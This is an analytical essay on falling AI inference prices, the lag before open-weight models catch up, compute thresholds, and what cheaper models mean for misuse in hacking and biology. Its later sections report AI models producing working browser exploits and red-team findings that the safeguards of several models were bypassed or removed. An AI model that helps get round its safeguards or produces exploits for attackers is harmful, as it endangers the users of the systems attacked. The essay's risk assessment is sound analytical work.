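# What falling AI inference prices mean for the spread of capabilities and for governance

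## What gets cheaper, and how a capability spreads

The price of inference, which means running a trained AI model to get an answer, has fallen a great deal since developers began selling access to large language models. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) when it began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. By early 2026, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did comparable or better work for ten cents per million, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), an economic study of the market. A drop that large changes who can use a capability and how soon after it first appears. It therefore matters for the risk of misuse and for laws that apply to models based on how much computing was used to train them.

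Most of that computing happens earlier, in training. A developer runs a model over enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all later users, but inference costs money with each question. This difference is central to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

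### Tokens and tasks

Sellers charge separately for the tokens that go into a model (the question, any documents, the conversation so far) and for those that come out, as the FinOps Foundation, an industry body for managing computing costs, explains. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. The bill for one query is then

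cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens).

The cost of a query depends on the listed price per token and the number of tokens used. That number varies enormously between models, because reasoning models generate long working before the visible answer and sellers bill that working as output.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave two models the same competition maths problem about lottery odds (*The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $14 per million output tokens and Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $3. Both answered correctly, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens while Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, nearly all of them for reasoning. The output cost about 1.4 cents from GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents from Gemini 3 Flash, so the model with the lower price per token cost about two and a half times as much.

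The model with the lower listed price produced the higher bill in 21.8% of comparisons across eight models and nine sets of tasks, and *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a count of roughly one in three from a set of 336. When Chen and colleagues excluded the models' reasoning from the bill, about 70% of these reversals disappeared. When they asked the same model the same question several times, the amount of reasoning varied by a factor of up to 9.7, so the cost can vary even for one model answering one question.

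Models also cut text into tokens differently. *Switchcraft* (2026), a paper on software that picks a model for each request, reports that a small Qwen model cost 29% more per query than OpenAI's GPT-5-nano despite its lower listed price, partly because it split the same inputs into about twice as many tokens.

Cost per task is the more useful unit. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent model-testing firm, calculates it by dividing the total cost of running a model through its Intelligence Index, a set of tests, by the number of tasks. Strictly, this is a cost per attempt, because the buyer also pays for failures. The figure therefore means little without the model's score.

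### A fixed capability and the best model

The price at fixed capability is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a given score on a given test. To track it, one picks a score, such as GPT-4's on a set of PhD-level science questions, and at each later date finds the cheapest model that does at least as well. Epoch AI tracked performance milestones this way, using the price per million tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead used the cost of running the whole test, which includes the extra reasoning newer models do, and found a slower but still steep fall of five to ten times a year. Whether a study finds a fall at all can depend on the unit. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices per token fell between January 2025 and July 2026, but could not establish a decline per completed task.

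The price of the best available model is a separate measure and need not fall. Claude Fable 5 launched at twice the token price of Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*). Its successor, Fable 5.1, kept the same standard token prices but cost 20% more per task, $3.76 against $3.14, because it used about 1.7 times the output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The $3.76 figure includes a steep discount on re-read input, without which the cost would have been about $5.16. Fable 5.2 then cut the standard token prices by a fifth.

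Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of three to eighteen a year, over much the same period in which the price of reaching a fixed score fell. Both can happen at once. In their example, if inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much of it, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Fable 5.1 shows on a smaller scale how expensive the last gains can be. Its second-highest effort setting scored 65 on the index at $2.72 per task, and its highest scored 66 at $3.76.

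A buyer who always wants the best model may therefore pay more each year, while one who is content with last year's best pays far less. The Decoder reported that on one business index, Fable 5 cost $3.48 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that scored 12 points lower, cost $0.03. To show how the price of a single capability could fall, Epoch AI uses the example of an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model. If the first AI to do this costs $50,000 to run, then at the fastest plausible rate of decline the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

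### Who gets a capability first

Cheaper computing might let small developers catch up with large ones, or it might leave the large ones as far ahead as ever. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model in which capabilities spread but the leaders stay ahead.

The model starts with a sum of money, *i*, that a developer spends on training compute. Hardware price performance, *f*ₕ, converts the money into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts the operations into performance, *p*. Chained together, they give

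*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute efficiency. As chips and training methods improve, the same *i* yields a higher *p*. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Performance here means a directly measurable quantity, such as the error in predicting the next word. A capability is something the trained model can do in the world, such as solving coding problems, and it may appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly.

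As compute efficiency rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Every developer, including the richest, can also get more performance from the same budget (the performance effect).

Some invented round numbers illustrate both effects. Suppose compute efficiency rises tenfold in each period and three developers keep their budgets constant. At the start, a model with Capability X would cost $500 million to train, and one with a more advanced Capability Y would cost $5 billion. The table shows each budget's equivalent at the starting efficiency and the capabilities it can buy.

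| Budget | At the start | After one period | After two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large investor, $100 million | $100 million: neither | $1 billion: X | $10 billion: X and Y |
| Smaller company, $10 million | $10 million: neither | $100 million: neither | $1 billion: X |
| Individual, $100,000 | $100,000: neither | $1 million: neither | $10 million: neither |

The training cost of X falls from $500 million to $50 million and then to $5 million, at which point the smaller company can afford it. But the large investor's money also buys more, and by then it has Y. The individual must wait two more periods for X. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the work, Heim and Pilz call the time before many poorer groups can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". If the capability is dangerous, defenders have that long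 to prepare.

The result rests on three assumptions: budgets stay constant, all developers share equally in efficiency gains, and each can use only the models it trains itself. Dropping either of the first two tends to favour the leaders. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Presumably a good part of that money goes on serving customers, so these figures overstate the growth in training budgets. Leading developers also keep many of their algorithmic improvements secret.

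By contrast, when performance on a task has a ceiling, the access effect brings everyone else level with the leader once the leader can no longer improve. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left little room to improve.

The largest investor usually reaches a new capability first, but there are exceptions. Some capabilities come from specialised models that need little compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A large developer with poor tests can also train a model with a new capability and fail to notice it.

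### From training costs to inference prices

All of this concerns the cost of training. Pilz and colleagues say that algorithmic efficiency also covers running a model, but they set that aside. How much of the argument applies to inference prices?

Hardware improvements carry over most directly from training to inference, since a chip that performs more operations per dollar can make both cheaper. Some algorithmic improvements also lower both costs. Better training methods let a small model match an older large one, and a small model costs less per token to run. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, has the same result. Other savings, such as getting a model to reason more briefly, have little to do with the cost of training. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models at about 27% accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025 o4-mini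 used about 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost was still roughly a third as much.

For a buyer of inference, the access effect corresponds to a falling price for the same capability, and the performance effect corresponds to a better answer for the same few cents.

Inference does not have the same barrier to entry as training. A developer must fund the whole training run before its model can answer anything, but users pay for inference by the question, and anyone with four dollars could run a typical index task on Fable 5.1 at full effort. The order of the three developers in the table reflects who can build a capability, and is little guide to who can use it once somebody offers it for sale.

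Inference prices also include the seller's margin. Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the recent fall to competition, which the training model does not include. The rates of decline for training and inference are also not interchangeable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum essay, compares an estimate that the training compute for a given performance halves every 8 months with Gundlach and colleagues' figure for inference, which implies a halving every 7½ months. The essay argues that the two rates measure different quantities and are close only by coincidence.

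### Three routes

The remaining assumption, that developers can use only models they train themselves, is the least realistic, because most people who use an AI capability have never trained a model. They can get it through a cheaper closed service, downloadable weights, or a new developer who trains an equivalent model for less.

The developer of a closed service keeps the model on computers it controls, so it can watch what users do, refuse requests and close accounts. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1, Anthropic's system passed requests it flagged on safety grounds to other models, which produced about 4% of the output. A closed service can also become unavailable, as Fable 5 was in June 2026 while it topped Artificial Analysis's index. A lower price for a closed service makes a capability cheap sooner but does not make it freely available. More people can afford to attempt misuse,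 and the outcome depends on how well the developer's checks hold. A compute threshold is unaffected as long as the cheaper service runs the same model.

Developers lose control of a model once its weights can be downloaded. Anyone with the file can run the model on their own or rented machines and modify it, including its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. Someone who stole a closed model's weights would be in much the same position. The release of downloadable weights determines when a capability becomes freely available, and it matters most when assessing misuse, because the remaining obstacles are the user's skill and the cost of the hardware.

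Retraining by a new developer is the access effect itself, and it often comes before the release of weights, as when a second company matches a closed model and then publishes the result. The first developer can't prevent this by guarding its own model. Retraining also weakens compute thresholds in a way that the other two routes do not. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8 months, then two years after a run of exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, a newcomer could match it with about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a legal threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the newcomer's model. Only better algorithms have this effect, because cheaper chips lower the price of a training run without changing the number of operations it takes.

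## How to estimate when a frontier capability will be cheap and freely available

An estimate has to give both the date when someone can buy the capability for a given price and the date when anyone can download a model that has it. Both dates are counted from the day the capability first appeared.

1. Fix the capability as a score on a test.
2. Find out when a model first reached that score, and what it cost.
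3. Apply a rate of price decline from that day.
4. Add the open-weight lag to the same day.
5. Add the further delay until a model with that score runs on consumer hardware.

The price keeps falling while open-weight models catch up, so one should not add the lag to the time the price takes to fall.

### The score and the starting date

A single benchmark is a poor measure of a model's overall ability. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, in July 2026, it charged a fifth of the token price of GPT-5.5, the flagship it had released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares the two on 23 benchmarks. Luna scored higher on 9 and lower on 14, including a test of recall from long documents, where it scored 41.3% against GPT-5.5's 81.5%. Someone who looked at only one of the 9 would have concluded that GPT-5.5's ability had become far cheaper within three months,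 even though anyone who needed recall from long documents would still have had to pay for GPT-5.5. It is safer to pick several benchmarks close to the job in question and forecast each one separately.

A model with high benchmark scores may still be unable to do the job. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its capability index, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. A forecast of the price of reaching a given score therefore covers only the model's part of the work. Retries, checking and human approval cost extra, and those costs may fall more slowly than the model's price.

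The starting date needs care too. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) date the release of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to January 31, 2025. In their example, o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, Luna did as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. But January 31 is the release date of o3-mini, a smaller model. According to Epoch AI's own table of models, o3 was released on April 16, 2025.

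If the example is really about o3-mini, only the name is wrong, and the price fell about 80-fold a year. If it is about o3, the same drop took about fifteen and a half months, a rate of more than 160-fold a year. The study's general trend does not depend on this pair of models. Forecasts of public access should use the release date rather than the announcement date. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, almost four months before releasing it, and that gap is about as long as the whole open-weight lag.

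### How fast the price falls

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the full Epoch AI study behind that example, gives the most up-to-date general estimate. On five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill, the price of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13x a year. Prices fell faster for maths, at 16x to 19x a year, and more slowly for game-based puzzles, at 7x to 10x.

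How fast the price of a capability falls depends more on its age than on its subject. The price of reaching a given score falls 66% a quarter (75x a year) just after a model first achieves it, but only 32% a quarter (4.7x a year) two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for something new, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

Other estimates range from under 2x to more than 3,000x a year, partly because they measure different things and partly because some are based on very little data.

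Gundlach and colleagues based their estimate of 5x to 10x on prices from April 2024 to November 2025, so it misses the price cuts of 2026. They too found that age or difficulty matters: the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31x a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7x a year. They also tried to isolate the contribution of better algorithms by using only open-weight models, which have thin margins because any host can sell them, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left a price decline of about 3x a year.

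The range of 9x to 900x per year comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). It used prices per token, which don't account for the extra reasoning of newer models, and some of its trends were very short. The 900x figure seems to be for the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, for which Epoch AI's data contain four models. That price fell from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 that December, a 62-fold drop in seven months. Reaching 900x requires extending the fitted line to a full year.

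With so little data, the estimate can depend heavily on the fitting method. A forum analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every...*, fitted the prices for one coding benchmark in three ways and got halving times of 2.43, 1.41 and 1.03 months, equivalent to price falls of about 30x, 360x and 3,200x a year.

At the low end, Zhu estimated that list prices per token at constant capability fell by only about 40% a year, or 1.7x. That index covers all models on sale, and a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model does much better than the average listing. The right figure depends on who is buying, so it would be wrong to average these estimates. For misuse or wide diffusion, the relevant buyer seems to be one who seeks out the lowest price.

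 The working range below is 5x to 13x.

### A $1,000 task

Suppose that a closed model can do some task for the first time, at a cost of $1,000. If the price falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it is

price = $1,000 / *r*ᵗ.

Roodman and Bye give only the starting and ending values of the slowing rate, so the last row of the table is based on the assumption that the quarterly fall shrinks in equal steps, from 66% in the first quarter to 32% in the ninth, and then stays at 32%.

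| Rate of decline | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | $200 | $40 | $8 |
| 13x a year | $77 | $6 | $0.46 |
| 66% a quarter, slowing to 32% | $26 | $3 | $0.59 |

The slowing rate gives the lowest price for the first two years, because the steepest falls come first. By the third year, the constant 13x rate gives a lower price than the slowing rate. It is a mistake to apply 13x to a capability that is already old. If a task has been possible for two years and still costs $1,000, the slower rate of 4.7x would bring it to about $214 a year from now, while 13x would bring it to $77.

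The price of the task will reach $10 in about 34 months if it falls 5x a year, about 22 months if it falls 13x a year, and about 16 months at the slowing rate. So a large disagreement about the rate moves the date by at most a year and a half.

### Why the price may leave the curve

Prices fall in jumps. Zhu found that half of the index's total fall came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models arrived. The index did not fall at all from January to July 2026. A $1,000 task may well stay near $1,000 until a cheaper model can do it, and then lose most of its price in a week.

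Du's *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 3.59 years for flagships, though flagship prices show almost no trend (R² of 0.031). This is partly because Du counts a model as a flagship if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model that gets cheap drops out of the group. Even so, a capability that only the newest flagship has will not get cheap by itself.

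*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the price cuts of summer 2026 by date. OpenAI announced Luna in June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. It cut both prices by 80% on July 30, and in September it replaced Luna with GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Its larger Sol model went from $5 and $30 to $2 and $10 over the same three months. Anthropic's Opus went from $5 and $25 to $4 and $20.

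These models probably became cheaper to run, and their sellers probably also accepted less profit. Anthropic stated that Opus 5.5 "requires less compute to serve" than its predecessor. OpenAI's own chart shows that DeepSeek V4 Pro would have offered better value than Luna if OpenAI had not cut Luna's price. The 725-fold drop in the GPQA example probably includes this cut, since $0.0004 buys only 67 output tokens at Luna's launch price. If so, a factor of five in that example came from one pricing decision. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* appeared three weeks after the decision, so the 56-fold fall in under six months that it reports may also include the price cut.

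Part of the fall in prices may come from developers giving up their margins, which they can do only once, or selling at a loss, which they can reverse by raising prices. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, asked how much of the fall would remain if the AI companies' losses were added back in. Nobody has published that calculation, but open-weight models offer a partial check. Many hosts sell the same model, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* points out that competition should push the lowest price towards the cost of serving it. If that price falls too, the fall probably reflects lower serving costs. A pessimistic estimate would include only the 3x annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. The $1,000 task would then cost $333 after one year and $111 after two.

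Scarce hardware could produce something like that case. Epoch AI notes that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Memory is also short. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity.

Benchmarks can also make the fall in prices look steeper than it is. If test questions leak into training data, a small, cheap model can match an old flagship's score without matching its ability. Zhu could check nine of the tests behind the index and found signs consistent with such leakage in six. Leaving out those six roughly halved the estimated rate of decline under two of three statistical treatments, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models. Tests that developers have not yet had time to train for are a better basis for a forecast.

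### From a closed model to a downloadable one

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its estimate in October 2025 was three months. Epoch measured the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for a test of furniture assembly from photographs and six to seven months for cyber tasks.

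Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index and compared individual releases. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model on December 3, 2026, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

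Those figures grow by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights appeared on November 4, and 175 days when Ergo was released. A forecast should add the lag at release, because that is how long the public waited. Even that lag leaves out scores no open model has reached yet, such as Fable 5.2's.

Suppose the first closed model that can do the $1,000 task appears on January 1, 2027. A downloadable equivalent would follow in early March at Kimi's lag, at the start of May at Epoch's average, or in late June at Ergo's lag. In May the task would still cost around $425 if prices fall 13x a year, or $250 at the slowing rate. The model would therefore be free to download well before the task was cheap to run, because anyone who downloads it still has to pay for the computing.

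An average lag may mislead if the capability depends on a new method. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a closed developer jumped ahead, and other developers then worked out how it had done so. The gap is therefore widest just after a breakthrough, when people are most likely to ask for a forecast. The time open models needed to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from one era to the next.

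### Running it at home

The leading open-weight models are far too big to run on a home computer. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up about 550 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits each, and a good consumer graphics card holds a few tens of gigabytes. Home users have to wait until a much smaller model reaches the same score.

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. It has not listed a newer measurement, so that figure is out of date, but its table of model scores allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted form of a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, scored about 145 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had passed that level ten months earlier, in April 2025. This is only one model, its score has a wide margin of error, and the downloadable version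 may do slightly worse, but the ten-month gap is consistent with the 2025 finding.

If the capability reaches home computers a year after it first appears, people could run the example task at home from around January 2028, about eight months after the open-weight release. High memory prices could delay this for many people, even if the models themselves are capable enough.

### What could lengthen the lag

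Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores in private before releasing the models. If so, the time between a capability first existing and being free to download is longer than the measured lag. This doesn't change the public date, because Raschka measures the lag from one public release to another.

Open-weight developers can also stop publishing their weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. The lag depends on very few companies. If Moonshot had not released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on December 3 could have been as much as 177 days behind instead of 93.

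The hardest thing to judge is how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. In a November Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed US official said Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

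Cloutier and colleagues come closer to the second view. In their account, rivals identify the key advances, reverse-engineer them and build them into their own models, and distillation speeds this up. The three months between Kimi and Ergo may partly reflect distillation, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to build competitors with their models' outputs, but Moonshot and Amazon differ in many other ways, and comparing one pair of models can't isolate its effect. If Washington is right and American developers block distillation, a lag of six months or more is the better assumption. If distillation is only one factor among several, blocking it would add less to the lag, and four months would remain a reasonable starting point.

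## How to judge the effect on misuse risk

A fall in price raises the risk of misuse only if price was stopping someone. The first step in judging a particular capability is to find out what an attacker lacks, which may be money for model use, skill, access to the target or physical materials. If it is money, the next step is to work out who could afford an attempt after each tenfold fall in price. The risk also depends on whether the developer's safeguards still work on the route by which the attacker gets the model, and on how much defenders can do before the attacker gets it. The answers differ a good deal between hacking and biology.

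### What an attacker lacks

In parts of computer security, defenders deliberately use price as a barrier. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, Firefox's developers long thought it unrealistic to eliminate every exploit (a working way to break in through a software flaw). So they tried to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. A model that produces exploits cheaply undermines that defence directly.

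Many criminals don't need new exploits. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, points out that flaws known for years still serve opportunistic attackers well, and had seen no rise in attacks through previously unknown flaws by September 2026. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, agrees that no single task holds most cybercrime back, but expects private AI agents to help with many tasks at once, so that one person could manage a team of them. Cheap models would mainly save such an attacker labour.

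The price of model use probably matters much less in biology. A million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2, enough for several long books, cost $40. Cutting that to $4 would save an attacker little compared with the cost of a laboratory, and the attacker would still need materials and practical skill.

The 2026 evidence on open-weight models in biology is mostly about what they are willing to answer. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored willingness and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could still count as compliant. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.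 On safety, it didn't* reports that the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biological tasks, and that the model refused none of those tasks.

These results show that a safeguard is missing, but not whether someone without training could carry out the laboratory work. The risk depends on that ability, which is harder to measure.

### What an attempt at hacking costs

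The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both ability and cost in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study. It compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each on a specific skill such as finding flaws or cryptography. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 suited someone with one to three years of it, 19 suited someone with three to ten, and eight called for an expert. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

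At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also used simulated networks, where a model must carry an attack through many steps by itself. One of them, a company network called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking even when new.

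AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. A model may also have the hacking skill for the next step but stall because it cannot keep a long plan going. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be a harder target. But AISI did not tune its set-up to the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

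For comparison with the costs, the last column shows how far the price of a fixed capability would have fallen between the two releases at the 13x yearly rate.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Actual fall | Fall at 13x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network, Opus 4.5 and GLM-5.2, 7 months apart | $85 | $46 | 1.8x | 4.5x |
| Tasks both always solved, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, 4 months apart | $15.17 | $6.12 | 2.5x | 2.4x |
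| Tasks both always solved, Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 5 months apart | $12.50 | $0.28 | 45x | 2.9x |

One comparison is well below the 13x rate, one matches it and one far exceeds it. Most of the 45-fold fall probably reflects differences in how Anthropic and DeepSeek price their models, since five months of technical progress can hardly explain it. The narrow-task costs also cover only tasks that both models solved every time. Those are probably the easier tasks, and the saving on harder ones could be much smaller.

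V4-Pro's network run used 100 million tokens, which cost only $1.19 at DeepSeek's prices, but it did not get as far as Opus 4.5 did for $85. Comparing prices at equal capability would require knowing how much V4-Pro costs to reach the same step, and it might not get there even with more tokens. An attacker can afford many attempts when the price is low, but this helps only if each attempt has some chance of success.

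Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on real software. Developers of open-source programs often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and attackers can learn from it in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, report that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for all six Firefox releases they tested, from September 17 to October 26. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

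Before they could do this for $1,000, they had to build a test environment and experiment. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000 in model use, and they spent about another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. The $1,000 is therefore the price of one more exploit for somebody who already has a working set-up.

A tenfold fall in price takes about 11 months at 13x a year and about 17 months at 5x. The $1,000 run would fall to $100 between September 2027 and April 2028, and a project like Epoch's would cost about $10,000 instead of $100,000. An intelligence agency can already pay $100,000, so it gains little. A small criminal group might hesitate to spend $100,000 but not $10,000, and after a second tenfold fall many individuals could afford the whole project. Further falls would add few new attackers, though they would let existing ones try more targets. The skilled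 staff time for the set-up would not get cheaper at the same rate.

### From an exploit to a mass attack

The Firefox exploits worked on test machines. To harm anyone, an attacker would also have to get victims to visit a malicious web page and then use the stolen files. Lambert (2026) uses this case in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* to argue that an exploit is only one step of an attack.

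A much larger test of that argument came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, recounts that researchers had found the bugs in 2024 and judged that nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a security team called Calif built working exploits with help from AI. PHP's maintainers released fixes on October 21, and attackers around the world started trying to exploit the flaws.

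By October 26 one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had confirmed 35 successful break-ins, all on decoy servers set up to be easy targets. No one had publicly reported mass exploitation, and two security companies had withdrawn earlier warnings. Two days later GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) listed 209,276 attempts on the firm's sensors and two confirmed successes, both from the same address.

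So a working exploit, worldwide publicity and a great many attempts did not produce a mass attack within the first week. We can't conclude much more than that, because attacks can go unreported and the security firm Trail of Bits said it had an unreleased exploit that worked reliably on ordinary servers. By November 4, a Tom's Hardware headline described the exploit as ravaging servers. On December 3, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been justified.

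A few weeks before the PHP flaws became public, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest hacking model of April 2026, had been open-weight from the start. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and there was little public sign of harm more than a month after its weights were released. After the October flaws, Lambert largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. One weakness of the argument is that defenders had worked with Mythos Preview for months before GLM-5.3 appeared, which they could not have done if Mythos Preview had been released openly in April.

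### Whether the safeguards survive

When a closed service gets cheaper, the developer's checks stay in place. These checks are imperfect. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of ways past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a company that runs its own model can fix such weaknesses and ban users. Attackers do use closed models, however. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions Boko Haram militants in Nigeria who used mostly closed models to plan attacks.

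Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, but these are often weak to begin with. Safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of ten exploit-development tasks, where the purpose was less obvious. When Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 for work they presented as a security exercise, they got no refusals from any provider.

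Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests, while the same methods failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the independent tests support their findings. Someone judging the misuse risk of a downloadable model should assume that its safeguards will not stop a determined user.

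### How much time defenders get

AISI defines preparation time as the period in which defenders can use a closed model's new capability before it becomes available without the same safeguards. Its tests imply a period of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) based their estimate on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in October. Both estimates are somewhat longer than the general lag of about four months.

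Fasano and colleagues report a lag of about five months for one important capability, building complete exploits without human help, which Mythos Preview had in April and GLM-5.3 had in late summer. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, which counts back from GLM-5.3's release in August to January or February, before Mythos Preview had appeared. GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview at building exploits but not at hacking in general. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but it was still behind the leading closed models.

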